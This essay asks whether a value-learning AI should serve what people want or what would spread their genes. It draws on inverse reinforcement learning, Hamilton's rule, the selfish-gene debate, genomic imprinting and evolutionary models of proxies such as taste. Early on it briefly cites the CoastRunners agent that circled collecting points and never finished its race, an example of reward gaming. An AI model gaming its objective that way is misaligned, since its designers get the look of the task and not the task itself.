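# Should AI learn what people want or what would spread their genes?

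## What would it mean for an AI to serve a person's genes instead of the person?

An AI that acts on a person's values needs an account of those values, and different accounts can lead to different actions. Suppose someone asks a household assistant to order a dozen doughnuts. If the assistant goes by the request, it places the order. If it goes by the person's health, it might suggest fewer doughnuts or something else. If it goes by the number of descendants the person can expect to have, the order matters mainly for its effect on their fertility, their survival through the years of raising children, and perhaps, if the doughnuts are for a party, their chance of meeting a partner there.

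An AI that serves a person's genes instead of the person sounds odd, but there is an argument for it. People like doughnuts because a liking for sugar and fat helped their ancestors leave descendants, so one might think the purpose of that liking is to produce descendants. The dispute is over whether this history gives an AI any reason to serve the person's genes instead of the person.

### Value learning needs a target

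Value learning means trying to build an AI that uses evidence to infer what people value and then acts on it, instead of pursuing a goal its designers fixed in advance. Fixed goals have often worked badly. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an agent that designers trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Designers who cannot write down everything people care about may hope that a machine can learn it by watching people.

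One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, does roughly this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer supplies a numerical reward and the system learns the behaviour that earns the most of it. The inverse version starts from examples of behaviour and looks for a reward they would maximise. Someone who walks past two cafés to reach a third presumably values something about the third, but it could be the coffee, the price, the walk or a friend behind the counter. Gabriel points out that many possible rewards will fit any one piece of behaviour.

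More data can narrow the set, but it cannot determine what the system should look for. Gabriel argues that designers still have to decide whose behaviour counts and by what standard, because people make mistakes and records of their behaviour include those mistakes. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that a system trained on human behaviour may mistake irrationalities for values and then optimise for them. For example, it might infer that a gambler who keeps betting to win back his losses values betting. Calling the betting an error requires a standard that the behaviour does not supply, and that standard is the target of value learning.

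In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad distinguish the normative problem of choosing a target from the technical problem of making an AI act on whatever values its designers intend. They observe that technical proposals often assume a notion of "human preferences" that is understood only intuitively. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), the preference-based approach dominates both theory and practice, sometimes under the names "reward" or "utility". So the usual target is already the person and not the genes, though "preference" can mean several different things.

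### Four kinds of preference

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) defines values as systematic preferences, meaning criteria by which someone consistently ranks some options above others. The ranking can depend on which kind of preference one examines. Suppose a woman tells her friends that she wants to spend her evenings reading novels, but on most evenings she watches television instead. Reading is her stated preference, and television is her revealed preference, the one her choices show. Her felt preferences are what she enjoys or craves, and these can conflict. At nine o'clock she craves another episode, yet when she opens a novel she enjoys it more. Her considered preference is what she would want after learning the relevant facts and reflecting on them. If she learned that she was losing an hour of sleep to late viewing, and thought about it for a week, she might settle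 on one episode and then a book.

People's choices may not reveal their values more reliably than their words do. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, notes that people may act against their values because their circumstances constrain them or because they are trading one value against another. Li also cites a study of two decision-making experiments in which about half the participants chose in ways that did not fit standard models of rational preference. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or heavily discounting the future, and that deprived people may learn to want very little.

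Considered preference avoids some of these problems, but nobody can observe it directly. The designer has to apply a corrective filter to what people say and do, and someone has to choose that filter. Gabriel also notes, following Hume, that a fully informed and instrumentally rational person could still want to harm himself or others.

### Natural selection from the gene's point of view

A gene is a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring, and many genes come in more than one variant. If a variant causes its carriers to leave more offspring than carriers of another variant, it becomes more common. Over many generations, this unplanned process produces adaptations, which are traits of bodies and brains that exist because they helped ancestors survive or reproduce.

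The gene's-eye view counts copies of gene variants instead of surviving individuals. It helps explain why some animals give up their own reproduction to help others, which puzzled Darwin. Worker honey bees, for example, leave breeding to their mother. In 1964 the British biologist W. D. Hamilton explained such cases in general terms. Relatives inherit copies of the same variants from shared ancestors, so a variant can spread when its carriers help kin as well as when they have young of their own. An individual's inclusive fitness is its effect on the spread of its genes by both routes, with relatives weighted by how closely related they are. Only the difference the individual makes is counted, so nephews who would have been born anyway add nothing.

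Hamilton's rule says when selection favours a costly act of help:

*rb > c*

Here *c* is the number of offspring the helper forgoes, *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative gains, and *r* is their relatedness. Relatedness is often defined as the probability that two genes, one picked at random from each of them at the same place in the genome, are copies of the same gene in a common ancestor. It is 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for a nephew or niece and 0.125 for a first cousin.

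Suppose a man gives his full brother money and land, and as a result has one fewer child while his brother has three more. Then *rb* is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so selection favours the gift. If the brother had only two more children, *rb* would equal the cost. If the recipient were a first cousin, three extra children would count for only 0.375, and selection would favour the gift only if the cousin had more than eight extra children.

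The value is one half, even though any two people share more than 99 per cent of their genes, because the rule concerns the variants that differ between people. If the man carries a rare variant that inclines him to help, his brother has about an even chance of having inherited it too, while a stranger very probably lacks it.

Biologists have measured both sides of the inequality *rb* > *c* in wild red squirrels in the Yukon. They took *c* to be how much the whole litter's chance of survival fell when a female adopted one orphan, and *b* to be how much the orphan's chance improved. Females adopted related orphans only when *rb* exceeded *c*.

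### Why a trait evolved and what its bearer is after

No squirrel does the multiplication. Hamilton's rule describes which dispositions spread, and it leaves open what goes on in the animal that has them.

The same gap exists in people. When a father sits up all night with a sick child, one explanation is that ancestors who cared for their young left more surviving descendants. Another is that he wants the child to get better. Both can be true, and the second does not reduce to the first. He might do the same for an adopted child, and if his own child died, the birth of two extra nephews would not make up for it, even though two nephews together carry, on average, as many copies of his genes as one child. Biologists call the evolutionary cause of a trait its ultimate explanation, and the mechanism at work in the individual, including any motive, its proximate explanation.

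Heylighen describes how what an organism wants becomes separate from what spreads its genes. He uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selector" for an internal mechanism that stands in for natural selection. Taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a bitter berry before it is poisoned. Without taste, selection would have worked by killing the animals that swallowed poison. But taste responds to bitterness, not to poison itself, let alone to the animal's prospects of having grandchildren. Something an organism pursues because it once went along with fitness is called a *proxy*, and sweetness is a standard example. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* suggests that evolution produced proxies in the case of food because it was easier for genes to build taste buds and connect them to an existing reward system than to connect the same rewards to a complex concept like nutrition.

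*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) reviews economists' models of how preferences evolve and reports that selection need not favour preferences that directly maximise expected fitness, particularly when organisms have limited information or a whole population faces the same risk.

We can therefore know why a desire exists without knowing what would satisfy the person who has it. For example, a couple who use contraception may get exactly what they want from sex.

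### The two targets

An AI that serves the person aims to satisfy *organismal preferences*: what the individual wants, likes or chooses, as shown by words, feelings or behaviour. An AI that serves the genes aims to satisfy *evolutionary preferences*, the outcomes that would spread the person's genes, described as if the genes wanted them. The second AI would use the person's wants only as clues to what would spread their genes or as a means of steering their behaviour, and it would treat a wish not to have children as an obstacle.

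The genetic target is less exact than it sounds. Brennan and colleagues describe a simple model in which copies of an agent all face the same choice between two actions. The first action succeeds in 80 per cent of generations, and the second succeeds in the other 20 per cent. Copies that chose the successful action reproduce, and the rest leave no offspring. An individual copy has the best chance of reproducing if it always takes the first action. But if every copy does this, the whole lineage dies out in the first generation when the second action succeeds.

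Let *p* be the share of copies taking the first action. Apart from a constant, the lineage's long-run growth rate is 0.8 ln *p* + 0.2 ln(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 0.8. In that mixture an individual copy succeeds only 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). So even an AI that cared only about reproduction would need to know whether to raise this person's own expected number of offspring or the lineage's long-run growth. The model rests on stark assumptions, and Brennan and colleagues note that relaxing them can change the best mixture. The instruction would still be ambiguous wherever a population shares its risks.

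Health is a different target from both what people want and what spreads their genes. Pregnancy spreads genes but carries medical risks. A vasectomy removes nearly all of a man's prospects of further children, though it leaves him about as healthy as before. A person can also prefer the doughnut knowing what it does to the arteries. An AI that aimed for health would be closer to what Gabriel calls alignment with interest or well-being, meaning what is objectively good for someone. If a woman of sixty-five asks for the doughnuts, a health-minded assistant may have more reason to object than when she was twenty-five. A gene-serving assistant would probably have less reason, except to protect whatever help she gives her children and grandchildren.

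A person's considered preferences, meaning what she would want after reflection, also differ from what would spread her genes. They can override what she says, chooses and craves today, but there is no reason to expect reflection to lead her to prioritize having descendants. Someone could understand evolutionary theory perfectly, reflect for years and still want no children. Even if a craving is bad for her, it doesn't follow that spreading her genes should take priority. The reasons against the craving are ordinarily her health or her own second thoughts.

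The Alignment Forum post *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* considers whether future AIs should respect people's taste for sugar and fat as it stands, or the values people would have if evolution had fully adapted them to the modern environment. It distinguishes even those adapted values from actual evolutionary fitness. Its own answer relies on reflective judgement, one of several possible targets between people's existing tastes and evolutionary fitness.

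### Where the question came from

The idea that genes have something like interests comes from the biology of the 1960s and 1970s. After Hamilton's work, and more widely after Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene* (1976), biologists got used to predicting which traits would evolve by asking what a gene would "want".

Researchers on value learning instead turned to evolution for a starting point. *Mammalian Value Systems* (2016) argues that a machine that learns values from behaviour must begin with some rough assumption about what it will find. It proposes starting with the values humans share with other mammals, and treats the rest of what people call human values as the product of human cognition and several thousand years of social and cultural change. A better starting assumption might let the machine learn from fewer examples and do less damage while learning.

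*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* gives evolution a larger role. It proposes to define human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes humans prefer. The post describes Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" as the long-standing definition of the target, and criticizes it as too loose. That definition is roughly what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be.

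*Mammalian Value Systems* uses evolution as a starting point for working out what people want, and the forum post uses it to define and explain those wants. Neither tells an AI to maximise anyone's descendants. An AI with a purely genetic target would replace a person's wants with the result that led selection to favour them, the spread of that person's genes. Few writers defend this target, so anyone assessing it must build much of the case for it from arguments made for weaker conclusions.

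## Do genes have preferences that could be satisfied?

An AI can satisfy the preferences of a person's genes only if genes have preferences in some sense. Nobody in this debate claims that genes have brains or feelings, but biologists have made good predictions by talking about what genes "want". This suggests that such talk means something, though it may mean too little to guide an AI's actions.

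### Talking as if genes wanted something

Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) explains this the way biologists often do, by saying that the workers want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. But he adds that a bee's nervous system is too simple for the bee to really want anything.

Saying that a gene "wants" something is shorthand for a longer explanation about selection. For example, a honeybee queen mates with many males, so most workers in a hive are half-sisters. A given gene in a worker has a one in four chance of having a copy in one of the queen's sons, but only a one in eight chance in a half-sister's son. Gene variants that inclined workers to eat each other's eggs therefore spread.

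The abbreviation is useful. Gardner (2019), replying to Okasha, argues that people solve some hard problems easily by thinking in terms of agents with goals, and that this also helps biologists derive testable predictions. For example, if the queen bee mated only once, the workers would be full sisters, and the chance that another worker's son carried a copy of a worker's gene would rise to three in eight. Someone who asks what the workers "want" will quickly guess that they should eat fewer of each other's eggs in that case.

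In *The Selfish Gene*, Dawkins used the same language for genes themselves. *The Extended Phenotype* (1982) then argued that a gene's effects can reach beyond the body that carries it. Okasha describes an ant infected with a liver fluke, which climbs a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself to the tip. A sheep is then more likely to eat the ant, and the fluke needs to get into a sheep to complete its life cycle. We can explain the climb by asking whose genes benefit from it, in this case the fluke's, but not by asking what the ant is trying to achieve.

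Dawkins felt free to talk about genes as if they had conscious aims, as long as he could always translate back into respectable terms. The philosopher Mary Midgley, in *Gene-juggling* (1979), thought he had broken this condition. She argued that self-interest requires a self and that DNA has none. In her view, Dawkins relied on the literal sense of "selfish", because he could argue from selfish genes to selfish people only if genes had motives.

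Dawkins (1981), in *In Defence of Selfish Genes*, replied that he had defined "selfish" by effects. An entity behaves selfishly if it improves its own chances of survival at another's expense, whatever it feels. By this definition, an oak tree would be altruistic if it grew fewer leaves than was best for it and so spared nearby saplings from its shade. *The Selfish Gene* gives this definition on its fourth page, and *Misunderstanding Richard Dawkins* supports him on this point. Midgley (1983), in *Selfish Genes and Social Darwinism*, apologised for her tone but kept her objection. She thought a word's technical sense should fall within its normal meaning, and "selfish" normally concerns motives. She suggested "self-replicating" instead.

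Dawkins seems to be right about what he meant, but Midgley's worry about vocabulary is still a good one, and it matters more when the vocabulary is used to instruct a machine. Saying that a vasectomy frustrates the preferences of a man's genes suggests that somebody has been let down. In Dawkins's sense of such words, the claim means only that fewer copies of those genes will exist, and whether that is bad for anyone needs a separate argument.

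### Can genes reveal a preference?

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller defends talk of genes' interests while arguing for "biomimetic" alignment, an approach to AI that borrows solutions from nature. He argues that genes relate to the brains they build roughly as people will relate to very capable AIs. In his analogy, genes are slow and stupid compared with the brain but still have to get it to do what benefits them.

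Miller grants that genes cannot talk and have no emotions or motives, but he thinks they can be treated as having revealed preferences. Genes have evolved machinery that corrects copying errors, so they apparently prefer not to mutate. They have also evolved defences against cancer, so they apparently prefer spreading slowly through new bodies to multiplying wildly inside one. Miller suggests that every adaptation can be viewed as a revealed preference.

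Biologists do reason about genes as if they made choices, but the comparison with people is weaker than it looks. When a shopper buys the cheaper of two coffees, her purchase is evidence of what she wants, though it can mislead, since she may have misread the label. A gene has no options to choose between. Some variants left more copies than others, and the genes we find today descend from those variants. This pattern is not evidence of an underlying preference. So a gene cannot choose by mistake, and there is no better-informed preference to discover by correcting its errors.

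Adaptations such as the body's defences are also evidence of what helped genes spread in earlier generations. The same defences might be useless or harmful now. Miller's examples don't show what to do when something that used to help genes spread no longer does.

### Is fitness something selection aims at?

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and psychology, argues that fitness is a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, not a goal of selection. He was answering people who say that evolution "optimised" humans for inclusive fitness and that humans then came to pursue other goals.

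He illustrates this with a breeder who owns 100 peppered moths and likes pale ones. Suppose one gene controls colour and has a pale and a dark variant. Thirty-six moths have two pale copies, 48 have one of each, and 16 have two dark copies, which makes 120 pale copies and 80 dark ones. The breeder lets all the moths with two pale copies breed, along with three quarters of those with one of each and half of those with two dark copies. If each breeding moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, the 120 pale copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. The pale variant's fitness is therefore 45, and the dark variant's is 32.5.

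The breeder wanted pale moths, not a fitness of 45. If he had preferred dark moths, the dark variant would have been fitter. In the wild, the selection came from birds, which caught more of the pale moths when soot blackened parts of England and more of the dark ones when the air cleared. Sotala concludes that selection has no single target and just favours different traits at different times.

Others reached parts of this conclusion long before. *Concepts of fitness and selection* argues that fitness, under each of four definitions including inclusive fitness, can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. This would explain why the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness. Midgley made a similar point in 1979, arguing that having maximum genetic fitness is the same thing as being selected, so it cannot be what selection is for.

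Natural selection does not reliably raise average fitness. Sotala takes an example from a textbook, in which some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The neighbours weaken, and the new trees spread. But growing a trunk takes resources, and once every plant has one, they all shade each other and produce less fruit than the bushes did. The philosopher Robert A. Wilson, reviewing Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), reports that Okasha reaches the same view and finds no theoretical justification for the general claim that natural selection maximises fitness. Biologists have to show case by case that organisms are well adapted.

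Okasha's book distinguishes two things that people talk about as if they were agents: evolved organisms, such as a cactus that "uses" its spines to keep animals from eating it, and natural selection itself, as when someone says that evolution was trying to produce good parents. Okasha thinks that treating organisms as agents is generally justified, but that treating natural selection as one often leads to confusion.

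Sotala's objection to the second habit succeeds. If selection has no aims, then a childless man has not failed to do what evolution wanted from him. But the objection doesn't affect the bee example, which assumes only that some variants spread because of what they led workers to do.

A defender of fitness could also reply that selection always favoured whatever moth colour was harder for birds to see. More generally, it favoured whatever left more copies under the conditions of the time. That is true of every selected trait, so it doesn't help until someone specifies the conditions and the rival variants. A weaker version of the "as if" reading therefore still holds. A biologist or an AI designer can decide to count copies and ask what would increase the count. But the designer can't claim to have found this goal in nature or accuse people of disobeying it.

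### One person's genes do not all "want" the same thing

An AI that aimed to serve "a person's genes" would be treating those genes as a team. Okasha argues that we can treat an organism as an agent only if it has "unity of purpose", meaning that its traits evolved because they contributed to one overall goal. This requires the genes behind those traits to have the same, or nearly the same, evolutionary interests.

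A person's genes usually benefit from the same outcomes. Each of us has two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and only one of the two goes into any given egg or sperm. Meiosis, the process that divides them, normally gives each copy an even chance. Neither copy can then improve its odds at the other's expense, so both spread best if the person carrying them has many surviving offspring.

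Some genes break the rule. Biologists call this meiotic drive. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry a version of the X chromosome with genes that destroy sperm carrying a Y. These males produce far fewer working sperm, which does them no good. But all their working sperm carry that X, so it can spread. Okasha notes that most of the fly's traits still promote its reproduction, while this one does not. An AI told to serve the fly's genes would have to decide whether to stop these genes from destroying sperm.

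Humans have subtler conflicts. For a small minority of genes in mammals, cells use only one parent's copy and keep the other switched off, an arrangement called genomic imprinting. The classic case is *Igf2*, which makes a growth factor that enlarges the fetus. In most fetal tissues, only the father's copy is active. When geneticists disabled the gene in mice around 1990, pups that inherited the broken copy from their father weighed about 60 per cent of the normal amount at birth. Pups that inherited it from their mother grew normally, since that copy would have been silent anyway. In mice, another gene, *Igf2r*, helps clear the growth factor away, and mainly the mother's copy is active.

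The biologist David Haig attributes this to the two copies' different stakes in the mother's other offspring. Suppose extra growth raises a pup's chance of survival by 40 percentage points but prevents the mother from having one later pup that would have survived. The copy from the mother has a one in two chance of being in that later pup, so the loss counts for 0.5 and outweighs the gain of 0.4. Now suppose there is only an even chance that the later pup has the same father. The copy from the father then has a one in four chance of being in it, so the loss counts for 0.25 and the gain outweighs it. If the mother always kept the same mate, the two copies would have equal stakes in her other offspring.

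The conflict can continue after birth. Suppose a man is deciding whether to pay for the education of his half-sister on his mother's side. A gene he got from his mother has a 50% chance of being in his half-sister too, while a gene he got from his father has no chance, at least through recent shared ancestry. Hamilton's rule would use the average, 0.25, which is wrong for both sets of genes. The biologist Robert Trivers went further and suggested that "we literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Okasha calls the idea interesting but speculative.

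Wilson questions how much we can conclude from unity of purpose. In some plants, genes in the mitochondria (the parts of a cell that supply its energy) make the plant unable to produce pollen. The plant passes these genes on only through its seeds, so the lack of pollen doesn't reduce their spread. Okasha treats this male sterility as a goal of the genes and not of the plant. Wilson asks why we shouldn't say that the plant puts up with its mitochondria, much as a person puts up with conflicting desires and is still one person.

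That may be a good reason to keep treating organisms as agents, but it doesn't help an AI instructed to serve the genes. A person with conflicting desires can weigh them and live with the result. Nobody can do this for genes, so when the mitochondrial genes gain and the rest lose, the designer has to choose how to add up the gains and losses. Inclusive fitness is one way to do so. It works well for most decisions because they affect most genes in the same way, but it is a total, so it can rise even when some genes lose.

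### What would the genes want about a vasectomy?

Even if there were no conflict among genes, "what the genes want" could mean what past selection favoured, what would spread the genes now, or what would keep them in existence longest. Writers switch between these meanings because the three often coincided in the past. They don't coincide for a man of forty who has two daughters, enjoys sex, wants no more children and asks an AI whether to have a vasectomy.

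Past selection gave him a sex drive and an attachment to his children. It did not favour refusing vasectomies, because the ancestors it acted on were never offered one. If the AI goes by the dispositions that selection produced, it has little reason to object to his having one. He will still want sex and be able to have it, and he may have more time for his daughters. We could instead describe what selection favoured as *fathering children through sex*, which a vasectomy would prevent. But we cannot use the history of selection to decide between the two descriptions, because for most of human history they fitted almost the same men.

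If the AI instead tries to work out what would spread his genes now, which is how people usually understand evolutionary preferences, it has to estimate the operation's consequences. Say he could expect 0.3 more children without the operation, allowing for accidents, a change of mind or a new partner. If each child goes on to have two children, the operation would leave him with 0.6 fewer grandchildren. Suppose the money and time it saves would lead his daughters to have 0.4 more children between them. He would still have 0.2 fewer grandchildren overall, so the AI should advise against it.

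But this result is for the average gene. Leaving aside the sex chromosomes, about a quarter of his gene copies went to both daughters, half went to only one, and a quarter went to neither. The operation benefits a copy that both girls carry. On average, half of the 0.4 extra grandchildren would inherit it, which makes 0.2 new copies, compared with only 0.15 through the children he would otherwise have had. Copies that neither girl carries gain nothing from the extra grandchildren. Natural selection could not have exploited this difference, because a gene cannot detect which children carry it. An AI that had sequenced the whole family could take it into account.

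The sex chromosomes and mitochondria add further conflicts. Both daughters have his X chromosome and neither has his Y, so his Y can spread through him only if he has a son. He will not pass on his mitochondrial genes even if he has more children, so they would spread more if he had the operation and spent the savings on his sister's daughters.

The AI could also suggest that he freeze some sperm before the vasectomy. A few sperm donors have fathered hundreds of children, and if he could do the same, the operation would hardly change how many he had. An AI trying to spread his genes might drop its objection and focus on getting him to donate.

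Another reading is that the man's genes would "prefer" whatever keeps them in existence longest. Dawkins gives this reading some support in *The Selfish Gene*, where he describes good genes as long-lived and calls genes "the immortals". Millions of other people share most of the man's gene variants, so the survival of those variants over the next hundred thousand years depends on whether humanity lasts, and his vasectomy makes almost no difference. Midgley wrote that if a gene were a conscious planner, it would have to count among its interests everything the gene pool needs, and so the whole species and even the ecosystem. An AI that followed this reading might ignore the man's fertility and work on preventing pandemics.

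For his rare variants, however, the AI might store his DNA in several deep freezers. It might also record the sequence on a computer, if a record counts as the gene. These measures could preserve a variant for a very long time without producing any children.

A gene can even die out because it spreads fast. If the fruit fly's driving X became common enough, and nothing evolved to suppress it, males would become scarce and the population could die out, along with the X. Midgley compared the problem to measuring a firm's profits, where the best policy depends on whether one counts them after six months or at the end of a long life. A firm's owners can say which they prefer, and the AI can ask the man whether he cares about next year or his old age, but nothing in his DNA determines when to count copies of his genes or which copies to count.

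## Why do people want things that do not raise their fitness?

Most people eat because they are hungry or because the food tastes good. Hardly anyone eats to have more descendants, even though selection favoured hunger because hungry ancestors ate and so left more descendants. In principle, selection could have produced a simpler creature that wanted only to spread its genes and was clever enough to work out that this requires eating. The reasons it did not also explain how a person's wants can come to work against the spread of her genes.

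### What a desire for fitness would require

Someone who wanted only descendants would need to know a great deal of biology. *Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) gives the example of vitamin A. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can favour whichever degree of liking works best, and nobody has to know why carrots help. It would be far harder for mutations to build a brain that knows from birth what vitamin A is, what it does in the body and how that affects reproduction. People may be born knowing some basic grammar, but a fairly complete description of basic grammar fits in a couple of dozen pages. A summary of what we know about nutrition would run to thousands, and Samuelson and Swinkels think it would probably still guide us less well than our tastes do.

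She could not learn these things from experience either, because the results come too late. *Fitness-maximizers employ pessimistic probability weighting for decisions under risk* points out that fitness is determined over a longer time than the decision-maker's life. A woman who wanted to know whether a diet had increased the number of her great-grandchildren would usually die before they were all born.

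People have too few children to learn much about which choices produce more of them. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) gives an example with two options. The first produces two children with a probability of two thirds and one child otherwise, and the second reverses these odds. Someone who tries each option once, sticks with whichever gave more children and tosses a coin if they tie will end up with the worse option a third of the time. She can then expect about 1.56 children. Someone with an inborn liking for the first option always chooses it and can expect 1.67. After ten generations, this difference would make the second person's lineage about twice the size of the first's.

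For most of human history, a sweet taste was a good sign of ripe fruit and so of energy, and the tongue detects it at once. An animal that likes sweet things will choose food well without understanding energy, as long as sweetness remains a reliable sign of it.

No sign is perfectly reliable. Heylighen's example is a fruit that is sweet but poisonous. A liking for sweetness can still be a good guide despite such exceptions, but selection removes animals whose likings systematically mislead them. Selection has also added further checks. An animal that feels pain will pull back from a thorn bush, and one that can also remember and imagine pain will avoid the bush altogether. Heylighen, following Campbell, describes the result as a nested hierarchy of vicarious selectors, the inner mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. These selectors act on different problems and over different periods,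 and he argues that the brain never combines them into a single score.

So there may be no single quantity in a person that represents her fitness. Heylighen says that organisms have a value system "aimed at" maximising fitness, but his examples show only that each mechanism helped often enough in the past. Any of them could still do harm today.

### Executing adaptations

The best-known statement of this weaker view is in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* by Tooby and Cosmides (1992), two founders of evolutionary psychology. They wrote that we should think of individual organisms as "adaptation-executers" and not as "fitness-maximizers", because selection cannot adjust an individual's behaviour to suit a particular situation. It can only change which dispositions are common in later generations.

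LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the difference with someone whose diet has too many calories and too few vitamins and minerals. Her taste buds still respond to food as human taste buds did when calories were scarce. If they instead adjusted to maximise her fitness, she might start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers unpleasant.

Adaptations can still be flexible. A cold drink, for example, is pleasant when we are hot and unpleasant when we are cold. But this flexibility is itself an adaptation to conditions our ancestors often met, such as overheating, and they seldom had unlimited high-calorie food.

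In *The Past Explains the Present*, Tooby and Cosmides conclude that present conditions and selection pressures are irrelevant to the present design of organisms. They attribute behavior that helps an organism's genes today either to chance or to adaptations that past selection built. If they are right, we cannot explain a man's wish for a second helping by showing that it helps his genes now, and he may have the wish even if it doesn't.

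### Nature as principal, the person as agent

The principal-agent model from economics makes the case for proxies more exact. In this model, one party (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who knows things the principal does not. Robson and Robalino give the example of a firm's owner and manager. The owner sees the profits but not how hard the manager works, so she offers him a contract that rewards results.

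In the evolutionary version of the principal-agent model, nature is the principal and the individual is the agent. The individual knows where this week's fruit is, but the information that fruit is good to eat comes from natural selection acting on many generations of ancestors who tried it. The contract is whatever the individual finds rewarding.

*Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) describes this as a metaphor for a long process of trial and error in which people whose desires best served their fitness came to dominate the population. The comparison with a firm is also loose, because an owner can tell her manager what she knows about the business but cannot decide what he enjoys, whereas selection can change what people enjoy but cannot give them information.

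*Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Rayo and Becker, 2005; final version 2007) applies the model to someone gathering fruit. She sees where the fruit and the dangers are, then chooses which way to walk or which tree to climb. Her happiness depends on how much fruit she brings home. Fruit stands for the tangible goals that used to lead to the spread of genes, which presumably included wealth, health, sex and the well-being of friends and kin.

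Rayo and Becker add two limits. Happiness has a highest and a lowest possible level, and the gatherer cannot tell two plans apart if their expected happiness is nearly the same. Under these limits, happiness best helps her choose if it jumps from its lowest level to its highest at the amount of fruit her best plan brings in on average. If that amount is 30 pieces, she should be as happy as possible with 30 or more and as unhappy as possible with fewer. If she moves to a richer valley where the best plan brings in 50, the threshold should move to 50, and a day with 40 will disappoint her although it would have delighted her before.

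The all-or-nothing threshold is an extreme result of a simple model, but the general idea fits the fact that people get used to good fortune. That idea also implies that felt satisfaction would be a poor measure of fitness, even in the conditions in which it evolved, because the gatherer with 40 pieces feels worse even though she has more food than she used to.

### When does rewarding food beat rewarding descendants?

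Samuelson and Swinkels show that someone who fully understood the causes and probabilities around her would do best by wanting only to maximise her expected number of descendants. A liking for food or sex would only distract her. They also show exactly when it stops being best to want only descendants.

Suppose a woman can either eat something or leave it. Let *D* be how much eating it changes her chance of surviving to reproduce, and let *d* be her estimate of *D*. Surviving to reproduce is worth 1 to her, and the act of eating is worth *y*. She eats whenever *y* + *d* is greater than zero. If *y* is zero, she cares only about surviving to reproduce.

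Selection favours the value of *y* that satisfies

*E*[*D* | *d* = −*y*] = 0

This means that when she is exactly undecided, eating should on average make no real difference. Rewarding the outcome alone (*y* = 0) is therefore best only if *E*[*D* | *d* = 0] = 0, that is, if she is right on average when she thinks eating makes no difference. If eating actually helps in those cases, people who enjoy it will do better than people who care only about the outcome, and if it does harm, selection favours a mild distaste.

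For example, suppose eating changes her chance of success by an average of 0.1 + 0.5*d*, where *d* is the change she expects. When she expects no change, eating raises her chance by an average of 10 percentage points. When she expects it to fall by 20 points, eating makes no difference on average. So selection favours a liking for eating worth 20 points, which makes her eat whenever her estimate is above minus 20 points.

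Now suppose she usually thinks eating will raise her chance by 40 points, when it really raises it by 30. She overrates food on average, but selection still favours a liking that pushes her to eat more. The liking changes what she does only when she is unsure whether to eat, and in those cases she underrates food.

The liking should also be stronger when her estimates are less informative. If the real difference averaged 0.1 + 0.1*d*, the best value of *y* would be 1, the same as the value of success, and almost nothing she believed could stop her from eating. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest that this is why we can't choose to go without blinking for long. We are unlikely ever to have good evidence that not blinking would be wise.

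A person who read all the evidence correctly would not need to like proxies for fitness. Someone who often misread it could do without this liking only if her errors cancelled out at the point where she was undecided. That is unlikely for every kind of choice she faces, so the condition for proxies is easy to meet.

The model can explain some desires that look like faults. Many people would rather not have cashews on the table, because they will either eat them or feel worse for resisting. Samuelson and Swinkels compare eating a steak that is already there with going on a hunt for one. A hunter can learn where the herds are this year, so his doubts about a hunt deserve some weight, but he can't learn from years of plenty that famine won't come next year, so his belief that he can safely skip a meal deserves less. Selection may therefore have favoured people who are bothered by an uneaten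 steak they can see and smell. Regret after giving in to temptation need not mean that the adaptation has gone wrong.

The account above assumes that people maximise a set of values, which some critics doubt. In *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*, Vromen objects that Robson's accounts of how such values evolved ignore useful ideas from other evolutionary theorists, and that including these ideas gives a somewhat different picture of behaviour. If people mostly follow separate rules of thumb, the equation above does not describe anything in their heads. They would still need proxies, since a rule such as "eat what is sweet" also saves them from having to work out their fitness.

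### When the environment changes

Suppose our ancestors ate two kinds of fruit. One had a sweetness of 2 and gave 40 kilocalories (kcal), and the other had a sweetness of 5 and gave 100 kcal. Both gave 20 kcal per unit of sweetness, so selection would favour a liking for sweetness that treats each unit as worth 20 kcal. Someone with this liking would choose between the two fruits as well as someone who could measure the fruits' energy directly.

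Then somebody invents a food with a sweetness of 8 that contains only 60 kcal. People value it as if it held 8 × 20 = 160 kcal. They prefer it to the old fruit that gives 100 kcal, and they might walk far enough to burn 120 kcal to get it. Their taste works as before, but sweetness is no longer a reliable guide to energy. This is a mismatch, in which an adaptation fails to serve fitness after the environment has changed. Artificial sweetener is an extreme case, with a strong taste and almost no energy.

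This error can lower or raise a person's fitness. Choosing 60 kcal over 100 is bad for a starving person's survival, but for someone who already eats too much, it could accidentally improve both health and fertility. The example shows only that her liking for a food no longer reliably indicates how much energy it contains. To know how the choice affects her fitness, we would need to know how much else she eats. In either case the food is as sweet as she thinks, so if she wants sweetness, she has made no mistake.

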